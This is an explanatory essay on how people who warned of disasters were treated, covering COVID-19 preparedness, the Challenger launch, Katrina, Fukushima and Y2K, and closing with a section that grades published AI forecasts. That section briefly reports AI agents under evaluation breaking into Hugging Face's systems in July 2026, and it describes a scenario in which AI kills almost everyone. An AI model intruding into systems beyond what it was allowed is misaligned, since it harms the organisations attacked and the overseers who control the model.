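The pandemic led to new institutions, some of which resembled what specialists had asked for. In 2019 the Monitoring Board had called for more investment and for money to go to the poorest countries. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries build laboratories, train staff and detect outbreaks. But a panel advising the G20 countries had asked for about $10 billion a year, and donors had committed only about $3 billion in total by 2025. Lawrence Summers, who had opposed Born in 1998, co-chaired the panel. Voters' indifference to preparedness spending, which Healy and Malhotra measured in the United States, may be one reason the fund is so small.

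After the Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration created a unit for global health security on the National Security Council staff, led by Beth Cameron. In 2018 the Trump administration merged the unit into a larger one, a decision Cameron publicly criticised in March 2020. Biden restored the unit in 2021, and at the end of 2022 Congress passed a law creating a permanent pandemic office in the White House. Its first director, Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general, was not one of the well-known people who had warned of a pandemic. The second Trump administration let the office lose almost all its staff in 2025, although the law requiring it remained in force.

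The WHO Pandemic Agreement has gone furthest on paper. WHO's member states adopted it in May 2025 to improve how countries prevent, prepare for and respond to pandemics. They postponed its hardest part, an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until member states finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline and still disagreed that July. Developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries feared handing over their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines that companies made from it (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*). Negotiators met again in September, before a UN meeting on pandemics (WHO, *Member States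 advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, 2026). In November, member states were aiming to finish the annex by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

The treaty's adoption is weak evidence of influence by people who had foreseen COVID-19. The best-known early advocate of a treaty was Charles Michel, president of the European Council, who proposed it in late 2020. The Monitoring Board had asked in 2019 for standard procedures for sharing samples, genetic data and medical products for pathogens other than influenza, so it has some claim to credit for the treaty's annex. Seven years later, governments still haven't agreed on the annex. The United States, which left WHO in January 2026, will not be part of the treaty.

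In a 2022 book, Gates proposed a standing team of about 3,000 people who would look for outbreaks and help countries stop them, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. Governments have not created it. His foundation spends billions of dollars a year, and much of his influence on health policy predates the pandemic, so it is difficult to say how much influence he gained from having been right. The organisers of Event 201 published seven recommendations on 17 January 2020 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2020), when the virus was already spreading, and Nautilus reported that governments and companies had mostly ignored them.

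### Conspiracy theories, threats and the critics who took office

Someone who predicts a disaster accurately can become a suspect. In 2020 conspiracy theorists pointed to Gates's talk and to Event 201 as signs that the organisers had planned the pandemic. A YouGov poll in May 2020 found that 28% of Americans believed that Gates wanted to use vaccination to implant microchips in people. In December 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center had to stress that a second scenario was also not a prediction (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021). Its staff had written that scenario, a story about communicating with the public during an epidemic in 2025 to 2028, between 2015 and 2017.

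Anyone who already thinks a plot is likely will treat an accurate prediction as evidence of one, because a person who plans a disaster can predict it. The more closely a scenario matches the event, the stronger that evidence seems, so Osterholm's vague warning about flu was much harder to use as evidence of a plot than a scenario about a coronavirus. In John, Blunden and Liu's experiments, people showed a milder form of this suspicion when they suspected a messenger of wanting the bad news to be true.

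Fauci faced worse treatment, mostly for his part in the response rather than for his 2017 remark. He needed bodyguards from the spring of 2020, and in 2022 a court sent a man to prison for threatening to kill him. On his last day in office, Biden pardoned Fauci in advance to protect him from prosecution by political opponents. Trump ended Fauci's government security a few days later.

In 2025 Trump gave the main US health posts to critics of the pandemic response. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing opponent of many vaccines, became health secretary. Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor of health policy, became head of the National Institutes of Health, and Marty Makary, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, head of the Food and Drug Administration. Bhattacharya and Makary got these posts despite forecasts that had proved far too optimistic. In March 2020 Bhattacharya and a colleague suggested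 that the epidemic might kill 20,000 or 40,000 Americans, not the two million some people feared. It killed more than a million. In February 2021 Makary expected the United States to reach herd immunity by April, but more than half a million Americans died of COVID-19 after that.

Their supporters admired their views on what the government should have done. Bhattacharya had co-written the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, which proposed protecting old and vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life. Most public health bodies rejected it, arguing that nobody could separate the vulnerable from everyone else. But many parents and some researchers later thought American schools had stayed closed too long, and they could credit him with saying so early. An administration that wanted fewer restrictions had no reason to prefer the people who had predicted the virus.

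The new officials reversed some of the policies that the warners had supported. In August 2025 Kennedy's department ended 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at Bright's old agency. By then Osterholm's centre in Minnesota had started its own project to review vaccine evidence, because he no longer trusted the government to do it. He still had the attention of doctors and journalists but had lost almost all access to the federal government.

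### The Global Health Security Index

Some of the people who warned of a pandemic had also ranked countries by preparedness, so researchers could later compare the ranking with deaths. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, and the Johns Hopkins Center published the Global Health Security Index with a research firm in October 2019. They scored 195 countries out of 100 on preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks, on health care, on following international norms, and on political and social risks. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average score was 40.2. Their main conclusion was that no country was fully prepared.

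On 26 February 2020 Trump told reporters that the country was "very, very ready" and cited its Global Health Security Index ranking, according to a White House transcript. PolitiFact judged that he had quoted the ranking accurately but left out the researchers' main conclusion. By the end of 2021 the United States had done badly for a rich country, placing 41st of 57 high-income countries ranked from lowest to highest age-adjusted excess deaths (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*).

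In an early reply, *The U.S. and COVID-19*, the GHS Index team pointed out that the United States had scored zero on public confidence in government and ranked 175th on access to health care. Cameron and Nuzzo argued in *Risky Business* that the struggles of the United States and other countries had confirmed the index's main finding. In October 2020, Nuzzo, Bell and Cameron tried to reconcile the country's overall ranking with its response in *Suboptimal US Response to COVID-19 Despite Robust Capabilities and Resources*.

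The team is right that these weaknesses were on record before the pandemic. But an index with more than 30 indicators will contain a low score for almost any country, so the same explanation would have been available for a failure almost anywhere. The testable part of the index was its weights, which expressed how much each weakness mattered compared with good laboratories and a skilled workforce. Those weights put the United States first, and according to Nuzzo and Ledesma the 2021 edition also ranked it first.

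In early comparisons, overall scores on the Global Health Security Index appeared to be poor predictors of COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found that higher scores were weakly associated with more reported deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* drew that conclusion from a group of mostly rich countries. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* observed that by 2022 most published tests had found that the scores failed to predict how countries fared.

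Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of COVID-19, and better systems for counting deaths. So a prepared country can appear to have done worse than an unprepared one that tests few people. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with more deaths per person early on (a correlation of 0.52), neither more nor fewer by the end of 2020, and fewer by July 2021 (−0.55).

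Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for age and undercounting in 183 countries by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number expected if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it. After adjusting for national income, each extra 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. At that rate, a country that scored 60 instead of 35 would have a ratio about 1 lower, a large difference when the world average was 1.79.

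Two of the people who wrote the October 2020 reply, Jennifer Nuzzo and Jessica Bell, also worked on this study, so they were partly checking their own work. The team still reported a result that did not favour them. Their main analysis used estimates of excess deaths from one research institute, and when they switched to estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the link between the overall score and deaths disappeared. Only the category for political and social risks, which includes government effectiveness and inequality, was still associated with fewer deaths. It also had the strongest correlation in the main analysis, at −0.59. Laboratories and surveillance, which pandemic specialists know most about, had a weaker link with deaths. In a 2024 study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, several of the same researchers, including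 Ledesma and Nuzzo, found that higher scores were associated with about 10% lower death rates 300 days after a country's first case. This appeared only after they corrected for age and missing data, and the result was barely distinguishable from zero.

Two other studies found a weaker link or none. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) adjusted infection and fatality rates in 177 countries for many more factors, including altitude, obesity and smoking, and found no meaningful link with any of 12 preparedness measures. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) found fewer excess deaths in high-scoring countries in 2020 and 2021 but little difference from 2022 to 2024. The link mostly faded when rich countries and emerging economies were analysed separately, which suggests that the index partly measured wealth.

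The index seems to contain some information about which countries would suffer most, but not enough to support a ranking of the top countries. Its designers were right that a pandemic would come, but that did not make them good judges of who would handle it well, and the error people noticed was their misjudgment of the United States. They still kept their standing among specialists, and Nuzzo went on to lead a new pandemic research centre at Brown University.

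### What the warners knew about stopping a virus

Some of the specialists' advice on what to do was mistaken or suited a different disease. In October 2019 WHO published guidance on controlling flu pandemics that advised against closing borders, tracing contacts or quarantining exposed people under any circumstances. New Zealand and Australia did all three and had some of the lowest age-adjusted death ratios in Ledesma and colleagues' study. They are islands, which makes closing a border easier, and COVID-19 takes longer than flu to cause symptoms, which gives officials time to trace contacts. The guidance may have been right about flu, but countries that followed plans built on it were preparing for the flu pandemic that Osterholm had described in 2005.

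Masks are a clearer case. In early 2020 Fauci and other officials told healthy people not to wear them, and in April the government changed its advice. Fauci later said he had worried about shortages for hospital staff. The Niskanen Center (2022), a think tank, began its account of technocrats' mistakes with this advice, before turning to the mistakes of politicians and the public. The error was within the specialists' own field, and their record of expecting pandemics did not prevent it.

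Other choices were only partly scientific. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections reopening schools would cause, but not how much lost education was worth accepting to prevent them. In the United States, the decision to reopen fell largely to governors and local school boards, who answered to parents and teachers and had little reason to ask who had predicted the pandemic.

Success also depended on whether people would follow the advice. Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. They estimated that the world might have had 40% fewer infections if trust between people everywhere had been at least as high as in Denmark, and about 13% fewer if trust in government had been at least that high. These estimates assume that trust itself caused the difference, which a comparison of countries cannot prove. If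 it did, the specialists needed the trust of people who had never read their warnings. Many of those people first heard of the specialists in 2020, when officials were already telling the public to stay at home.

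## Warners who were sidelined, and warnings that did not come true

Journalists and historians usually find warners by starting from a disaster and looking back. Richard Clarke, the former White House counterterrorism coordinator, and R. P. Eddy, another former National Security Council staff member, did the same for the first half of *Warnings* (2017), their book on experts whom officials ignored. Searching this way turns up few people whose warnings did not come true. It does turn up people who were right and lost their jobs, but readers tend to remember only the vindication.

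### Clarke and Eddy's criteria for a warner worth hearing

Clarke and Eddy's book begins with seven case studies, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Shelf Awareness, in its review *Warnings* (2017), introduces them as "accurate visions of looming disasters". Clarke and Eddy drew a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors from these cases. Garber, in another review titled *Warnings* (2017), notes that they offer it as an aid to an analyst's judgment, not as a formula.

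Clarke told Big Think that the factors fall under four headings: the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics. A good warner is a recognised expert who works from data, feels personally responsible for speaking out and has typically "never predicted a disaster before". Serious critics dispute the data, while others reject the warning out of hand. At an MIT event about the book, Clarke said that genuine warners ask other experts to prove them wrong, MIT News reported.

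Many of the other factors explain why people ignore a warning, not whether it is true. Officials may not understand the data, may have other plans, or may never have seen such an event, even when the warning is mistaken. Suppose that 90% of warners who prove right are data-driven and insistent, and that 80% of those who prove wrong are too. Seeing these traits in a warner would then multiply the odds that the warning is right by only about 1.1. Seven accurate warnings can be used to estimate the first percentage but not the second.

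The rule that a warner must never have predicted a disaster before is more useful, because it excludes habitual alarmists. But it would also exclude Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a Japanese seismologist who warned about earthquakes in cities before he warned about nuclear plants. Meredith Whitney, the bank analyst who was right about Citigroup and wrong about city defaults, is one of the book's seven successes. The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) credited Clarke and Eddy with choosing warnings well but doubted that they had explained how they did it.

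The second half of the book is a fairer test, because Clarke and Eddy chose its cases before the outcomes were known. They examined experts' warnings about pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, artificial intelligence, internet-connected devices and genetic modification. In The Pennsylvania Gazette they called those experts "very likely to be right". A pandemic came within three years, but most specialists had already expected one. The asteroid warning could take centuries to test, so nobody will be able to judge the whole list soon. Clarke and Eddy also proposed a National Warning Office in the White House, which no administration has created.

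### Roger Boisjoly and Allan McDonald after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, made by the company Morton Thiokol. Rubber rings, which stiffen in the cold, sealed the joints. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on the company's task force for these rings, had written that leaving the problem unfixed could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order", according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026).

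The night before the launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). Forecasters expected between 18 and 26°F overnight. NASA officials answered that the engineers could not prove the rings would fail. One fact in the officials' favor was that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's executives first supported their engineers and then overruled them. The company's $800 million contract with NASA was up for renewal that year.

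Allan McDonald, who directed the booster project, was at the launch site and refused to sign the approval for Challenger's launch. According to Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), he gave three reasons: the cold joints, ice that might damage the shuttle, and rough seas where ships would recover the boosters. Only the joints caused the accident. Some of the engineers who had warned about the joints were also slightly wrong about the timing, expecting an explosion at ignition. Still, few people have warned of a disaster so exactly, naming the part, the conditions and the day.

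Both men then told the presidential commission what had happened. McDonald stood up in a closed hearing to correct a NASA official, and Boisjoly handed over his memos. Thiokol demoted McDonald. In his own account, the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly says the company cut him off from NASA and from the redesign of the joint, and that a senior executive scolded him for airing the company's "dirty laundry". Boisjoly stopped going to work in July 1986. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts congressman, threatened to bar Thiokol from government contracts unless it restored both men, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utahn Allan McDonald dies* (2021).

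Accounts disagree about what happened next. Michigan Public says that the company made McDonald a vice president in charge of the redesign, and that the new joints worked when flights resumed in 1988. Boisjoly wrote that McDonald got only his old job back, and that the people behind the original bad joint ran the redesign. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) that speaking out destroyed McDonald's career, which can't be right because he stayed at the company until 2001. Boisjoly left early in the redesign and later sued the company, so he is a weak witness to the redesign's final stages.

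Boisjoly also wrote that some colleagues who had kept silent were promoted. If he is right, warners did worse than silent peers in the same company, a comparison that most case histories lack. But this is one hostile account, and he doesn't name the people promoted or say how many there were.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Roger Boisjoly a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility. By then, according to an obituary quoted in Physics Today's *National newspapers remember the late rocket engineer Roger Boisjoly*, Thiokol had cut him off from space work and colleagues had shunned him. He spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and lecturer on ethics. Deseret News' *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol* reported that a judge dismissed his claims for $3 billion in 1988, calling it "ridiculous" to suggest that the company had meant the Challenger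 launch to hurt him.

NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the people who decide on a launch. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and investigators again blamed barriers that kept safety concerns from reaching senior managers. By then Boisjoly had concluded that the government should abolish NASA, but nobody in power took up the idea.

### Ivor van Heerden after Hurricane Katrina

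Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of New Orleans in August 2005. Ivor van Heerden, deputy director of the hurricane centre at Louisiana State University, was one of many people who had warned that a strong storm could cause such flooding. He then led Team Louisiana, the state's investigation of why the levees failed. He blamed the US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that had designed and built them, and in June 2006 the Corps admitted faults in its design.

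Van Heerden's trouble with the university came from this diagnosis more than from his earlier warnings. Jed Horne, who wrote a book about Katrina and took van Heerden's side, describes the dispute in *Too late to save face but time for LSU to settle* (The Lens, 2013). The university forbade van Heerden to speak in its name and questioned his credentials, although the state had been paying him for years as a hurricane expert. It also tried to remove him as head of Team Louisiana, but the governor insisted on having him back. It warned that it would fire him if he testified as an expert in lawsuits over the levees, and he testified under subpoena.

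In April 2009 the university took away van Heerden's title as deputy director and told him that his job, which was untenured, would end in May 2010. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the centre's director stepped down at the same time and that officials planned to change its research direction. These changes are the closest thing to an innocent explanation for the university's decision. Van Heerden sued in 2010, claiming that the university had feared losing federal grants (Claims Journal, 2010).

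In October 2011, a judge rejected the university's argument that he had criticised the Corps as an employee, which would have weakened his free speech claim, but threw out his claims of conspiracy and breach of contract (Claims Journal, 2011). The two sides settled in February 2013, a week before the trial, so no jury decided why he lost his job. The Reveille, the student newspaper, reported that the settlement was $435,000, of which the university itself paid $50,000. FIRE, a group that campaigns for free speech, put the total cost of fighting the case at about $1 million.

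The newspaper reporters who had foreseen the flood had no such trouble, and their employer had nothing to lose if they were right. In 2002 John McQuaid and Mark Schleifstein described in the New Orleans *Times-Picayune* how a hurricane could flood the city. After Katrina many people cited their series, and the paper won two Pulitzer prizes for its coverage of the storm.

### Katsuhiko Ishibashi and Kunihiko Shimazaki after Fukushima

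On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of about 14 metres into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan. The water knocked out the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (Tepco), said the wave was far larger than anything scientists had predicted. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, saw growing evidence that poor regulation and plant design were to blame.

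Clenfield (2011) reports in *‘Nuclear Earthquake’ Scientist Was Dismissed* that Ishibashi's 1994 book argued that Japanese building codes left cities at risk, and that his boss took him to the Construction Ministry to apologise for it. Five months later the Kobe earthquake killed more than 6,000 people, and the book became a bestseller. In 1997 he warned of a combined earthquake and nuclear disaster. Haruki Madarame, who later headed Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, dismissed him as "a nobody in nuclear engineering", according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission head dismissed seismologist* (2011).

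Ishibashi (2007), in *Why Worry?*, wrote that the risk was especially high at Hamaoka, south-west of Tokyo, and at the plants on Wakasa Bay, but he did not single out Fukushima. In 2006 he had left the panel revising the earthquake guidelines because he thought it was underestimating how strongly the ground could shake. He was mainly concerned about shaking, whereas most investigators think that the tsunami disabled Fukushima's safety systems. He was right about the kind of disaster and weak regulation, but less right about the place and mechanism.

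In May 2011 Ishibashi (2011) told a committee of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that he was disappointed that his 2005 warning there had had no influence. That December the Diet appointed him to its ten-member commission to investigate the accident. The commission called the disaster man-made and did not rule out that the earthquake had damaged safety equipment, though later investigators found little evidence of this. Like Brooksley Born, he helped to judge his own warning. He had already got part of what he wanted in May, when the prime minister asked the Hamaoka plant's owner to shut it until it had better protection. The stated reason was the government's own estimate of earthquake risk.

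Kunihiko Shimazaki's warning was easier to check because it specified the event, region, period and probability. In July 2002 a government body published a forecast that he had played a central part in writing. It put the chance of an earthquake like that of 1896, which had caused an enormous tsunami, at 20% within 30 years somewhere near the Japan Trench, according to The Japan Times' *State ignored predictions 10 years before 3/11 tsunami, says seismologist* (2016). The nuclear regulator asked Tepco to simulate a large tsunami, and Tepco declined, according to court testimony reported by The Japan Times (2018). "They completely ignored me in order to save Tepco money," Shimazaki said in The New York Times' *Nuclear Disaster in Japan Was Avoidable, Critics Contend* (2012).

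Japanese courts have disagreed about how much weight the forecast deserved. Judges acquitted Tepco's former executives of negligence because they did not think the forecast reliable enough to require shutting the plant, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In 2022 it had rejected compensation claims against the state, reasoning that the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that a sea wall designed for the forecast would probably have failed.

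In September 2012 Shimazaki became deputy chairman of the new Nuclear Regulation Authority, responsible for checking how well plants could withstand earthquakes and tsunamis. His demands made one utility raise its assumptions about earthquake risk and effectively prevented another restart. He left after a single two-year term. Saito and Hamada, in *Independence of Japan's nuclear regulator questioned after shakeup*, quote a utility official who called his departure a "small victory". The government said he wanted to go, while Global Post's *Gov’t presents candidates for nuclear regulatory body commissioners* (2014) reported that some pro-nuclear legislators in the ruling party had opposed keeping him.

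Shimazaki's next warning earned no deference. In 2016 he studied the earthquakes that had struck Kumamoto that spring and concluded that the equation used to estimate earthquakes at the Oi plant could give too low a figure. The Asahi Shimbun's *NRA dismisses former expert member’s Oi plant warning* (2016) reported that his old agency, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, called the argument "groundless". He told Reuters that the agency's conclusions were "ludicrous". No seismologist sat on the authority by then. Shimazaki had led the team that reviewed Oi, so his warning implied that he had missed something, which may have made it easier to dismiss. In 2020 a court in Osaka revoked the plant's approval because the authority had not allowed properly for uncertainty in its earthquake estimates, and the government appealed.

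### Famine, swine flu and the year 2000

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that the world's death rate would rise substantially. Famines killed perhaps a few million people in that decade, and the death rate fell. He could not fairly claim that his warning had prevented the famine he predicted, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yield wheat when the book appeared.

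In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich and two colleagues that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich's side chose $1,000 worth of five metals, and the loser would pay the change in their inflation-adjusted price by 1990. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet was a poor test of either man's theory, because metal prices are weak evidence about famine and the result depended on the decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) calculated that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods since 1900.

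Ehrlich lost standing among economists, who still cite him as an example of a failed warning, but he lost very little among ecologists. In 1990, the year he paid Simon, he won both a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest awards in ecology. John Holdren, who had helped choose the metals, became President Obama's science adviser in 2009.

David Sencer, the director of the US Centers for Disease Control, lost his post after a warning he gave did not come true. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Sencer recommended vaccinating almost everyone in the country, but the virus never spread beyond the base. More than 40 million people received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme in December, after finding that the vaccine seemed to cause Guillain-Barré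 syndrome, a rare paralysing illness, in about one in 100,000 people who received it. A new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

His advice may still have been reasonable. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study for that same health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but that nobody gave the president a number. A 10% chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 could justify making a vaccine, though perhaps not injecting it before the virus spread. The scientists would also have met most of Clarke and Eddy's criteria. They were recognised experts with laboratory data that no critic could show to be wrong, but they drew the wrong conclusion from the data.

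The year-2000 problem is harder to classify. Many programs stored a year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, publicised the danger in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". By common estimates, governments and companies then spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Very little failed on 1 January 2000.

The economist John Quiggin and other sceptics pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs answered that those places depended less on computers or used software that its suppliers had already fixed. The defenders' best evidence is that, before 2000, engineers set clocks forward on unrepaired systems and watched some of them fail. The danger was therefore real, but that does not justify all the spending or the more extreme forecasts. The economist Edward Yardeni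 had put the chance of a global recession at 70%. None came in 2000, and he went on working as a well-known market forecaster.

De Jager correctly wrote in 1999 that people had done enough work to avoid the worst, but people still called the Y2K problem a hoax. John Koskinen, who had coordinated the federal government's repairs, fared better. He became the city administrator of Washington in 2000 and later ran the Internal Revenue Service. Most employers have more use for experience in managing repairs than for a record of predicting problems.

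### Blame, quality and the careers of whistleblowers

Only some warners are whistleblowers, meaning people who report wrongdoing, usually by an employer. Boisjoly and McDonald clearly are. Rothschild and Miethe (1999), in *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation*, surveyed American whistleblowers and found that about two-thirds had lost their jobs or had to retire. Retaliation was worst when they disclosed practices that the organisation regularly relied on to make money. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American companies accused of fraud between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

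Broader surveys find less retaliation. In surveys of US federal employees in 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. These surveys include minor complaints that managers may have handled well, while the other two studies concentrate on serious disputes. Boisjoly's case was a serious dispute, so the higher figures from those two studies are probably the better guide to the risk he ran.

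If the quality of a warning determined how the warner was treated, the people who gave the most exact warnings should have fared best. Another possibility is that exposure to blame determined it, in which case the warners whose employers or funders stood to lose should have fared worst.

| Warner | How exact the warning was | Who stood to lose if people believed it | What happened to the warner's position |
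|---|---|---|---|
| Boisjoly | Named the part, the conditions and the day | His employer | Left the company and the space industry |
| McDonald | The same | His employer | Lost rank, then regained it under pressure from Congress |
| Van Heerden | General before the storm, precise about the cause afterwards | An agency whose grants his employer wanted | Lost his job |
| Ishibashi, 1994 | General | The ministry his institute belonged to | Had to apologise |
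| Ishibashi, from 1997 | Named the kind of accident but stressed other plants | Utilities and regulators, not his university | Kept his chair until he retired, then joined the inquiry |
| Shimazaki | Gave a region, a period and a probability | Utilities and regulators, not his university | Gained office for one term |
| Ehrlich | Gave a decade and a scale, and was wrong | Nobody who employed him | Kept his chair and won prizes |
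| Sencer | Gave no probability, and the pandemic did not come | The government that had acted on his advice | Lost his post |

Exposure fits these cases better than accuracy does. Boisjoly gave the most exact warning and was among those who suffered most for it, while Ehrlich was badly wrong and suffered little. Ishibashi's two rows compare the same person in different positions, and he had to apologise only while he worked for an institute of the ministry he was criticising. But exposure can't explain why McDonald recovered and Boisjoly did not, since they had the same employer and much the same evidence, and Markey's threat covered both of them. McDonald was more senior and went back to work, whereas Boisjoly found the company too hostile to return to.

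Job security could also explain much of the pattern. Ehrlich had tenure and van Heerden did not, and Shimazaki's fixed term let the government replace him without dismissing him. The eight famous cases in the table are not enough to separate the effect of job security from that of exposure.

Some people blame the warner's manner instead. At the MIT event, the former counterintelligence chief Joel Brenner said that many warners have "a special talent for burning bridges". Horne calls van Heerden pugnacious, and Boisjoly corrected his managers in front of investigators. But Hidden Brain's *The Cassandra Curse* describes how Andrew Natsios, who ran the US foreign aid agency, got results even though he was loud and aggressive by his own account. In 2003 he told senior officials that violence in the Darfur region of Sudan was escalating. The government sent billions of dollars in aid and later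 imposed sanctions, although hundreds of thousands of people died. Natsios already held a high post, and the people he was accusing were in Sudan, so his colleagues could act on his warning without admitting any fault.

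## AI predictions on record and how they have been scored

Most of the warners described so far left only a few sentences to compare with the disaster afterwards. Some people who warn about artificial intelligence have published long, dated predictions, and readers are already grading them, although the feared catastrophe has not happened. A partial test came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

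### The main predictions

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of AI development up to 2026. Most of its claims have a year attached, but few have numbers. Kokotajlo told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had tried to describe the most plausible course of events without being confident in every detail.

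In April 2025 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published AI 2027 with four co-authors. The scenario runs month by month and includes figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. In it, an AI that programs better than the best human engineers arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows within the year. In one of the two endings, AI kills almost everyone.

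A long scenario is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained 20 independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them came true would be about 1%. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific hypothesis is still valuable. The title *AI 2027* also misled many readers about the date. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. But Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and Lifland gave it a 50% chance by 2031.

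Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run an AI research institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. Even the sympathetic *Book Review* accepted this only with a "probably". The claim has no date, nobody can test it without building superintelligence, and nobody would be alive to score it if it came true.

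Sceptics have also put predictions on record. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of that year no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had agreed on for a bet about 2027. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that scores such claims, judged him correct. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two Princeton computer scientists, predicted that the large economic and social effects were decades away, which will take a long time to test. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not be meaningfully improving itself and that nothing "particularly scary" would have happened. Many people would say that the second claim failed in July 2026, but the word "scary" leaves room for argument.

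*2025 in AI predictions* found that most of the predictions it scored for 2025 overestimated AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Brundage had said that capabilities dangerous enough to cause hundreds of deaths or billions in damage would apparently arrive that year, a prediction the list rates as likely false. Its compiler points out a selection effect, since people who expect little from AI soon are less likely to publish predictions about it.

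### How the 2021 essay did

Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions had all been right, and then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo had expected the US to limit chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He had also expected a surge of AI propaganda that mostly did not come.

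*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. The grader assessed 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. (A reader pointed out that the published totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 of 9 claims right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader also rated how hard each claim was to foresee when Kokotajlo made it, and rated all the wrong ones as at least speculative.

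This is a good result for such detailed claims, but the grading took only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, and the grader changed several scores after talking to Lifland. The grader mentions that the novelist Isaac Asimov did worse on a similar scale, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, so the comparison isn't a suitable one. Nobody seems to have graded other forecasts from 2021 in the same way, so we can't tell how far ahead of other well-informed people Kokotajlo was. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was at each point, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

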